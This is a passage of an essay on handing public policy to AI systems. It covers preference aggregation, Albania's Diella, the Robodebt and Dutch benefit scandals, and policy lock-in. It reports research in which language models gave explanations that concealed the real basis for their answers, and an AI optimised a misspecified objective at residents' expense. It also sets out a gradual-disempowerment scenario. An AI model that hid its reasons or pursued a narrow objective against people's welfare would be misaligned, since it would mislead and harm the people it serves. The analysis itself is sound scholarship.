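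This method of scoring, the Borda count, already plays a part in training chatbots. Companies train them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, showed that when the people choosing want different things, the usual training method implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count. The engineers may not have chosen that rule or known they were using one.

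Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting gives a consistent answer in some cases. If voters' opinions fall along a line, as they might on the speed limit, and each person likes options less the further they are from his favourite, the median voter's favourite wins. A designer can also avoid the theorem's result by collecting information on how strongly people feel. But adding up strengths of feeling requires deciding how one person's strong wish compares with another's, and survey answers can't settle that. More computing power doesn't help, because the theorem applies to any rule for combining rankings, however complex.

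### Writing down a measure of welfare

A government could itself choose a formula for welfare instead of combining rankings. *The AI Economist* (2022), by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues, tested this with taxes. Their simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. Some were more skilled than others, and all disliked work. A second AI acted as the government, setting income tax rates and sharing the revenue equally. The workers and the government learned by trial and error, adapting to each other.

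One of the government's objectives was

score = equality × productivity

where productivity is total income and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all incomes are the same. An earlier version of the research, from 2020, reported that the AI's taxes scored 16% better than the best rival, a formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. They did so even though workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between years of high and low income. When paid human players took the workers' place, the AI's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on this trade-off.

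The simulation is useful for finding tax-dodging strategies that a theorist might overlook. It is a limited guide to real tax policy because the economy in its main experiments had only four to ten workers and no firms, schools, pensions or foreign trade.

The formula is also a political choice. If one economy produces 100 units with equality of 0.6 and another produces 80 units with equality of 0.8, they score 60 and 64, so the AI chooses the more equal one. If the designer replaces equality with its square root, which gives it less weight, they score about 77 and 72, and the AI chooses the richer one. Economists can say which tax produces which economy, but they have no special authority to choose the exponent. Zheng and colleagues also ran their system with a different objective that counted how unpleasant work is and gave extra weight to the poor. Changing the objective can change the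 best tax even when the simulated workers stay the same.

People can see an exponent and argue about it, but a formula can also leave something out without anyone noticing. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so an AI that keeps improving the features in its objective takes resources from the others. They worked out the conditions under which this leaves people worse off without limit.

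For example, suppose a town has 100 units of money to divide between homes and flood defences. Residents' welfare is the sum of the square roots of the spending on each, but the AI's objective counts only homes.

| Spending on homes (the AI's score) | Spending on flood defences | Residents' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the AI makes residents better off, because the town had too few homes. Welfare peaks when spending on homes and flood defences is equal, but the AI's score keeps rising, so the AI keeps moving money to homes until the flood defences have none left. Residents are then worse off than when it started. In this example their welfare can't fall below 10, but that limit wouldn't exist if they couldn't live without flood defences.

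Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let people update the objective as the AI works. If officials inspected the town when it was spending 64 units on homes, noticed the shrinking levees and added them to the objective, welfare would stay at about 14 or rise a little. The model supports revising the objective often over trying to write a perfect formula at the start. Their other remedy is to let the objective refer to everything people value, for example by penalising the AI for changing what it wasn't asked to change, but this requires the AI to measure those things.

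Both remedies are sensible, but in the model only one person gives instructions, and that person can tell when the world has become worse. An electorate would have to agree on what the objective left out and notice it in time. If the objective left out levees, for example, voters would not notice during a dry decade.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky tried to avoid writing the formula at all. He imagined people who were better informed and "more the people we wished we were". A very powerful AI would act only where these people's wishes broadly agreed, and it would need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it.

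Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone, and to give people less reason to fight over who controls the AI. An objective written by the most enlightened people of 1800 would have contained serious moral errors, and one written today probably would too. If people would drop those errors after learning and reflecting more, an AI following their extrapolated wishes would drop them too. No other proposal discussed here could correct people's mistaken goals in this way while letting its supporters claim that the AI still follows those people.

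Yudkowsky also saw several ways the calculation could go wrong. A person's wishes might be contradictory, or small changes in the assumptions might lead to very different results. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person whose wishes it was based on. When the distance is great, errors are hard to detect. If an AI announced that the residents of Massachusetts would, on reflection, want to abolish private gardens, they would find the result bizarre whether it came from insight or a programming error. He considered giving a human a final veto over the result, which would catch some errors but make that human very powerful.

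Connie Rosati had already raised a deeper problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argued that a person can't become fully informed about every life open to them and remain the same judge. To know what life as a nun is like from the inside, they might have to become someone who can no longer appreciate life as a gambler. Their verdict might also depend on which life they learned about first, and whoever designs the extrapolation would have to choose the order.

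Others object to the choice of whose wishes count. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asks whether the calculation should include children, people in comas, future generations or animals. Including only living adults would settle some of the most disputed questions in politics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel distrusts the extrapolation because the idealised person may have little in common with the real one. He has suggested combining people's current goals and beliefs instead, which would stay closer to what they actually think but preserve more of their mistakes.

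Nobody has built such a system, and Yudkowsky considered the 2004 paper outdated soon after publishing it. A ministry that wanted something similar today could only ask a language model what informed citizens would want. Based on the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the answer would probably be close to the model's own default stance.

### Public input into developers' rules

Those default stances depend partly on rules that AI companies write. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. The Model Spec places some of OpenAI's rules above customers' instructions. A government that built an adviser on such a model could therefore choose the adviser's objective only within the company's limits.

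Companies have sometimes tried to consult the public about these rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They turned the more widely supported suggestions into a constitution and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, reports that this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The resulting model showed less social bias on a standard test than a comparable model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and was about as capable.

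The experiment showed that a group of ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI. The organisers still chose whom to invite, removed or merged some suggestions, and decided how much agreement a principle needed to be included. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, although it later added a principle from the public exercise about respect for disabled people to the rules for Claude 3.

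OpenAI took a different approach in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec and found that they mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some rules and declined or postponed other changes. This method shows what people think of concrete answers, which may be more informative than asking about principles. But a company that chooses the questions and decides which results to accept is only consulting the public, and can still do as it pleases.

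Anthropic published its latest constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its own staff wrote most of it, with comments from outside experts. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This is a welcome limit on Anthropic, but Anthropic wrote the rule, trains Claude to follow it and can rewrite it. Public consultation would restrict companies much more if they had to adopt the results or explain to an independent body why they hadn't.

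### Diella and the power of the builder

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs the country's virtual minister, Diella, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. Prime minister Edi Rama denies that Diella makes final decisions, but Digi24 reports that he has promised that public tenders will become completely free of corruption.

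An AI system can strongly influence tenders without making the final decision. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, who directs AI at AKSHI, said the plan was for Diella to help draft the terms of each contract, set the criteria for bidders and estimate the maximum price. He said the person who accepts its suggestions remains responsible. But if the criteria require experience that only one company has, the official who signs the contract can choose only that company. Whoever decides what Diella looks for when drafting the criteria therefore has considerable power over public money.

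The agency's conduct therefore matters. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of helping to rig tenders for a criminal group, partly by using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Other suspects allegedly intimidated rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone has used Diella's platform for wrongdoing.

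These remain allegations. In August 2026, IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had charged the officials but that none had been indicted. On 3 November, Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* still described Karçanaj as under investigation. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month.

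Past corruption could distort a new AI system through its data, even if the engineers are honest. Kaso said that Diella would estimate maximum prices partly from past contracts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fair price for a software contract is €1 million, but corrupt officials inflated half of past contracts to €1.6 million. A system that used the average would set the maximum at €1.3 million, and future suppliers could overcharge by 30% without breaking any rule.

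Rama's argument for Diella still has some merit. He has called Albania a nation of cousins, where officials constantly deal with people they know. An AI that applied the same criteria to every bidder would not favour relatives, and auditors could examine one system more easily than the private judgments of hundreds of officials. But this moves the opportunity for favouritism to the people who build and adjust the system. The opposition politician Jorida Tabaku told reporters that if those running such tools lack integrity, AI could become a black box that centralises power. Rama himself joked about Diella at a conference in Berlin, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father," according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

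Nobody can yet test either side's prediction. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert interviewed for the article knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In September, the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. By Rama's own figures, ordinary reforms can also achieve a good deal with little help from Diella. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that procedures negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year.

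Opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and operating Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 without ruling on the substance. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to the summary in 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The court said that using a technological tool can't create or transfer a public power, so responsibility stays with the official or body that holds the power by law. Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should hear the case in full and that a minister must be a human being who can answer for decisions.

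The ruling partly answers the opposition's question about whom the police would arrest. It identifies who is responsible for signing a contract, but it will be harder to hold anyone responsible for an objective that engineers built into the software years earlier. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court did set some useful conditions for public bodies that use AI: they need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data.

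Rama has moved in a similar direction. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying, when he announced the second system, Gjoni, that people would be able to check the procurement process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". A losing company could then see whether the software had applied its criteria correctly. The company would also need to know who had chosen the criteria, what data they came from and which alternatives the builders had rejected to find out whether they were fair.

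## Can delegation make mistakes harder to undo?

Whoever chooses the criteria for a system like Diella will sometimes choose badly, and the harm depends partly on how long the choice stands. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theory should start by asking how institutions can stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, since every system will sometimes put such people in charge. Philosophers since Plato, he complained, had mostly asked who should rule. He defended democracy because it lets citizens remove a government without bloodshed, which is valuable even if they often vote unwisely.

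Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar argument about policies in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). Like the American philosopher John Dewey, she treats laws as experiments. A community predicts what a law will do, lives with the results, and uses elections, petitions, protests and the press to report what went wrong. One of her examples is community forestry in South Asia. Groups run by men managed forests poorly, partly because they excluded women, who gathered much of the wood and knew things about the forest that the men did not. On her account, a community can recover from a mistaken vote if the people harmed by it can make themselves heard.

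An AI could therefore choose better policies than voters and still serve them worse, if its mistakes lasted much longer.

### Error rates and reversal rates

The reversal rate is the chance per year that someone notices a mistaken policy and undoes it. If this chance stays the same from year to year, then

expected mistaken years per decision = chance of a mistake ÷ reversal rate

because a mistake with a 25% chance of reversal each year lasts four years on average. The figures in this table are invented.

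| Who decides | Chance of a mistake | Reversal rate | Average life of a mistake | Expected mistaken years per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 40% | 25% a year | 4 years | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| AI | 10% | 2% a year | 50 years | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |

The AI makes a quarter as many mistakes as the voters, but each one lasts more than twelve times as long. It does better than the voters only if its reversal rate exceeds 6.25% a year (0.1 ÷ 1.6), a quarter of the voters' rate.

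With these numbers, a ten-year trial would also favour the AI, even though it is the worse arrangement in the long run. In the first ten years after a decision, voters would live under an AI's mistake for 0.9 years on average, compared with 1.5 years for one of their own. The AI would fall behind only after about 19 years, when nearly all the voters' mistakes would have gone and two thirds of the AI's would remain.

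### How two automated errors ended

Nobody has measured how often governments reverse policies chosen by an AI, because no government has let an AI choose policy for long enough. The closest cases are the Australian and Dutch benefit scandals, in which much simpler automated systems applied policies that politicians and officials had already chosen.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. It looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing the income they had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly figure, so the system spread that figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest. The system would record her as earning A$1,000 in every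 fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing, and would calculate a debt. She would then have to disprove it, perhaps with payslips that were several years old.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such rulings, so few people heard of them. The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

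In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. It demanded back a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, for errors as small as a missing signature. From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped select claims for checking, partly based on whether the applicant was Dutch. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws pursued the story with the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing repayments for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and officials have since recognised many more.

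Elections did little to correct either error. The Australian government won the election of May 2019 while Robodebt was running, and the four Dutch parties that resigned also formed the next coalition. Courts, reporters and individual legislators corrected them, years after the first clear warnings. This supports Anderson's broad view of democratic correction more than Popper's emphasis on removing governments. It also shows that a reversal rate depends on two things, whether somebody notices the mistake and whether somebody with power acts on it.

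Correcting a mistake could be harder when an AI chooses the policy. Amato could win because a law defined what she owed, and the averaging method violated that law. Suppose instead that a law let an AI set minimum lot sizes, and the AI set them badly. A homebuyer could show a court that houses had become scarce and still lose, because a bad policy is not necessarily unlawful. Voters and politicians would then have to correct the policy themselves.

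Automation can also make mistakes easier to undo. Robodebt made the same error in every case, so a single concession undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. If caseworkers had each made different mistakes, the people affected would have had to appeal separately. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) notes that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has found the fault.

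A newer Australian system shows how a tool's design can stop people from correcting even obvious mistakes. Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter information about older people into a tool that decides how much care funding each person qualifies for. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened were given less support. Assessors were well placed to notice mistakes, but the article reports that they could not override the result. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review.

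### Why the reversal rate could fall

A government that hands a task to an AI may gradually lose the people who could take it back. If an AI set lot sizes for ten years, the housing department would probably stop hiring planners who knew how to do it. Officials who came to distrust the AI would then have nothing to replace it with. If the same AI wrote the rules for every town, officials would also find it harder to tell whether the policy was working, because a town with few new homes might have no neighbour with smaller lots to compare itself to.

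Good early performance can make this worse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in a model of a personal assistant. In the model, an assistant that closely matches its user's views earns his trust, so he uses it more, and its influence then ties him to the preferences it first learned. He can still override it, but only if he notices that he needs to. The voters whose AI representatives had out-of-date profiles of them had the same problem.

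Old policies are also harder to undo when nobody knows the reasons for them. Suppose a town requires large lots because its wells are running low. Once it has a public water supply, anybody who knows the reason can propose smaller lots. If an AI derived the requirement from hundreds of variables and nobody recorded which ones mattered, residents would have no way to tell that the reason no longer applied. Governments can add to the difficulty by hiding their use of the system. According to iTnews, Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. None had published a policy on how they used the technology.

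An AI that learns its goals from past choices may also keep acting on values that people have given up. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriages in 1996 and about 70% in the early 2020s. An AI that had learned the public's goals in 1996 and never updated them would have enforced a view that most people no longer held for much of the period since. Wihbey (2024) argues in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that AI systems learn from the human past, but democracy often depends on preferences that people have not yet revealed.

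Regular surveys may be a poor check on the AI, because the AI may already have influenced the answers. Wihbey argues that if people form their opinions with the help of AI, a system that learns from those opinions is partly "aligning with itself".

### When an AI learns from opinions it has shaped

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, a group of people want to estimate something, such as how many homes a zoning law would add, and each regularly receives a little private evidence. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and tells each person the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs and passes the result on again.

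Whether the errors fade or grow depends on

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the right answer. If it is greater than 1, the probability that it does so is zero, however much evidence arrives.

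Each trip around the loop multiplies old confidence by the product. If the product is 1.1, confidence based on the first few pieces of evidence is about 117 times as great after 50 trips, while new evidence keeps arriving at the same rate. Any error in the early evidence then outweighs everything people learn later. If the product is 0.9, only about 0.5% of the early confidence remains after 50 trips, so new evidence can correct the error.

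With 100 users, even low trust, with weights of just over 0.1 in each direction, is enough to pass the threshold. The model makes lock-in this easy by assuming that the AI has no information except users' beliefs and that users never realise it is repeating those beliefs back to them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and an AI's own sources of knowledge would work against lock-in. They also say that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so adding millions of users would not automatically push the product above 1.

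They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, starting them with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that could see all their opinions and summarised them. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. For example, the average opinion on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court moved from about the middle of the scale to 0.9 out of 1. The simulation shows what can happen, but it is weak evidence about people because the researchers told the copies to consult the authority and set how much they should trust it.

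The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They reasoned that if the loop was operating, the variety of ideas in users' messages should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human data replaced an older one. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas did so after all three updates they could test, although one of the three results was unreliable under other measures. But over the whole period, the variety of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, the estimated effects of updates were negative on all six measures of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

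Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. A loss of variety also doesn't establish lock-in, since people might agree more because they have learned something true. Another reason to doubt lock-in is that, in the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI disappeared within months. But a voter who consulted the same AI every week would keep renewing the effect, and nobody has tested that over several years.

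Designers may be able to weaken the loop by training an AI to give less weight to reports that derive from an AI. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers fed such reports back to models, along with people's repetitions of them, none of which contained new evidence. The training reduced the resulting errors by roughly 65% to 77% in one family of models and 79% to 91% in another. A real system would also have to identify which opinions came from an AI, and survey respondents may not remember where they got theirs.

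### Governments that need their citizens less

Even voters who notice a mistake and agree about it need some power over the government to undo it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could erode this power without any dramatic takeover. Governments listen to citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. People can strike, emigrate or refuse to comply. If AI systems did most of this work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could ignore the public much more easily. Some political scientists make a similar argument about oil states, whose rulers can fund the government without taxing their citizens much.

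Kulveit and colleagues think that economic and political losses would reinforce each other. Companies that earned more from AI could lobby for rules that let them replace more workers, who would then have less money and influence to oppose those rules. The reversal rate in the earlier calculation could then fall towards zero, even if everybody knew which policies were mistaken.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because AI needs reliable electricity, long supply chains and paying customers, and a society whose institutions were breaking down might struggle to provide them. A crisis could then interrupt the process and let people regain control, though the crisis itself would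 cause hardship.

Another difficulty for the argument is that politicians in rich democracies compete hard for the votes of retired people, most of whom do no paid work. Elections can therefore protect people who have little economic power, at least while somebody enforces the results. The scenario is most plausible where AI also replaces the officials and soldiers who would enforce them. The argument is still theoretical, and nobody has evidence that delegating policy to AI has made a government less dependent on its citizens.

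### How long do voters' own mistakes last?

In the invented example, voters undo a quarter of their mistakes every year. The real rate may be far lower. In *Persistence in Policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 policies voted on in close referendums in American states since 1900. He estimates that narrowly passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20 years later by more than 40 percentage points, and that much of this difference remained after a century. He attributes the persistence to declining public attention after the vote.

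If the gap between narrow wins and narrow losses shrank at a steady rate to 40 points after 20 years, it shrank by about 4.5% a year. Voters who err 40% of the time and undo their mistakes that slowly would average almost nine years of mistaken policy per decision, compared with five for the AI. In the original example, the AI does better whenever the voters' annual reversal rate is below 8%. The comparison is rough, because many of the policies in Freitas-Groff's data were probably good ones that voters had no reason to undo. Still, it seriously challenges the assumption that democracies correct themselves quickly.

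Democracies also make some decisions hard to reverse on purpose. Amending the American constitution requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A defender of AI rule could ask why an AI that changes course slowly would be any worse. One answer is that a constitution mostly limits what governments may do and leaves ordinary policy open. Its text and amendment procedure are also public, whereas a government might not discover that it depends on an AI until it tries to stop using it. Most constitutions are also less permanent than the American one. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that they typically last about 19 years.

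The calculation so far also leaves out good policies that voters abandon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that voters correct 25% of their bad policies each year but replace 10% of their good ones with bad ones. In the long run, about 29% of policies will be bad. If an AI corrects only 2% of its bad policies each year but replaces 0.2% of its good ones with bad ones, the long-run share is about 9%. By this measure the AI is much better, despite its very low reversal rate.

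That advantage depends on circumstances staying the same. Suppose changing circumstances also turn 3% of good policies bad every year, as when a rule meant for large families stays in force while households shrink. The long-run share of bad policies rises to 34% for the voters and 62% for the AI. The AI does worse because it rarely changes policies, so those that turn bad tend to stay in force.

A parliament may not return to a housing law for decades, but an AI could check the law against new data every month. If it corrected half of its bad policies each year, the share of bad policies in the changing world would fall from 62% to 6%. Frequent review is the best reply to the worry about lock-in, and it works well for mistakes that come from poor forecasts. An AI that predicted a zoning law would add 10,000 homes can detect that it added only 500. But if the AI has the wrong objective, it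 will approve the same mistake at each review, because the policy is succeeding by that objective.

Suppose half of the AI's mistakes in the original example come from poor forecasts and half from a wrong objective. If the AI's own reviews correct the forecasting mistakes at a rate of 50% a year and people correct the others at 2%, the expected total is 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 2.6 mistaken years. That is about half the earlier figure but still worse than the voters' 1.6. The AI does better than the voters only if a wrong objective causes less than about 29% of its mistakes.

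### Keeping the delegation revocable

Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. A legislature could apply the same idea to an AI by granting it power for a fixed period. Suppose the grant lasts five years and politicians review the AI's policies before each renewal. If each review catches half of the remaining mistakes, a mistake lasts ten years on average, and the AI's expected total falls from five mistaken years to one. The AI does better than the voters in the example only if each review catches at least 31% of the remaining mistakes.

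Politicians don't always reconsider a policy when it is due to expire. Congress set the 2001 Bush tax cuts to expire at the end of 2010, but extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. By then, people had arranged their finances around the cuts, and letting them lapse would have raised taxes on millions. Departments could similarly come to rely on an AI, and ministers facing a deadline would then renew its powers because they had no other way to do the work.

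A legal power to revoke the delegation has the same weakness, so a government would need to keep enough trained staff to manage without the AI. It could leave a few towns outside the system and have human planners set their lot sizes. Those planners would keep their skills, and people could compare the AI's policies with theirs. This would cost money and might leave some towns with worse rules for a while, but it would preserve the experiments that Anderson thinks democracies learn from.

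Australia has begun to regulate automated decisions, though mostly decisions about individuals. *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (Carroll & O'Dea, 2026) explains that from 10 December 2026, government agencies and many companies must say in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions software makes or substantially helps to make, and what personal information it uses. The requirement covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt. It would help people notice automated decisions but give them no new power to reverse them.

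The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials on preparing legislation, requires a law to expressly allow any administrative decisions that a computer will make under it. The law must also normally name the position of the official who is ultimately responsible. This gives citizens somebody to challenge, although no official could personally check hundreds of thousands of debts. Parliamentary committees also check whether the system would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual judgment.

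Stronger rules are still only proposals. A bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across the federal government, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is preparing its own framework, but Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reported on 5 November that the government had not said when it would publish a draft of it, and that the lower house was still considering Chaney's bill. A separate government bill on disability support would let computers exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said in a post quoted by iTnews that this bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

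For AI systems that set policy, Caputo's tests are more useful. He bases them on how American legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. The agency must consider the evidence, give its real reasons at the time, and let the public comment before it makes a rule. A court can check much of this without being able to judge whether the decision was right.

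Caputo applies these tests to rules for AI companies, such as the level of risk at which they must test a model thoroughly, and he calls his analysis preliminary. The tests also apply fairly well to housing. An instruction to find the lot size that adds the most homes without overloading the sewers would pass the first test, because residents could later check whether the AI had followed it, but an instruction to make housing policy better would fail. Public comments would add local knowledge that the AI lacked, and could show that its objective left out something residents cared about.

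The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to enforce, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the examples in a multiple-choice test so that the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to inspect an AI's internal workings, which could reveal more about its reasons than a court can learn about an official's. Until they can do that reliably, a published reason is most useful when it contains a prediction outsiders can check, such as the number of homes a rule will add by a certain date.

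Other AI systems could do some of the checking. If three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of catching a mistake in a given year, there is a 49% chance that at least one will catch it. If they all tend to miss the same mistakes, that chance could be as low as 20%. As with Špecián's AI advisers, a government would gain most from reviewers that made different mistakes. The reviewers would still only notice faults, which the assessors in Australia's aged-care system could already do. Somebody outside the system would need the authority to suspend a policy when a reviewer found a fault, and enough independence from the minister to use that authority.

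## If an AI decided better, would its rule be legitimate?

Suppose an AI had a sensible objective, chose better policies than any voter, expert or parliament would, and corrected its rare mistakes quickly. A person with the authority to suspend its policies would have little reason to do so. If this AI set the minimum lot size in Massachusetts, would the state have a right to enforce that rule, and would residents have a duty to obey it?

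Philosophers often use "legitimacy" for the right to enforce a decision and "authority" for the power to create a duty to obey it. Some writers think good results could be enough for both. Arandjelović, of the University of St Andrews, argues that researchers should look for ways to use AI to replace democratic systems with better ones. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the reasons against expert rule into instrumental ones, which concern bad consequences such as greater inequality, and non-instrumental ones, which would apply even if the consequences were good. If we assume that the AI decides better, most of the instrumental reasons no longer apply. The main remaining question is whether people have a claim to govern themselves even when they do it worse.

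### A right to competent decisions

The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), begins his case for epistocracy with three imaginary juries. One ignores the trial and convicts, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, even if he is guilty. From such cases he derives a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if the people deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. He applies the principle to voters because they choose governments, which impose decisions of this kind.

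A natural reply is that everyone should have a say in the rules they live under. Brennan answers that voting also gives people a say in the rules others live under. In an electorate of n people, each voter holds 1/n of the power over the others, and he thinks those others can fairly ask why a careless voter should have even that much.

Brennan would restrict voting to citizens who can show their competence. He concedes that this might be unjust, because some people could reasonably object to the test. He claims only that it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote and would probably produce better results.

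Brennan's principle sets a minimum standard of competence, so it supports AI rule only if every human alternative falls below that minimum. A patient can complain that a surgeon is incompetent, but not merely that a better one works in another city. Likewise, if a parliament or a group of well-informed voters is competent, the principle gives citizens no claim to an AI that would do better.

Brennan also applies the principle to each decision separately. Even if a jury has decided every other case well, the state shouldn't enforce a verdict that the jury is known to have reached carelessly. If officials knew that an AI had set one town's lot size from corrupted data, its excellent record elsewhere wouldn't justify enforcing that rule. Someone would therefore have to check individual decisions, even if the AI was right 99% of the time.

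### Why being right may not be enough

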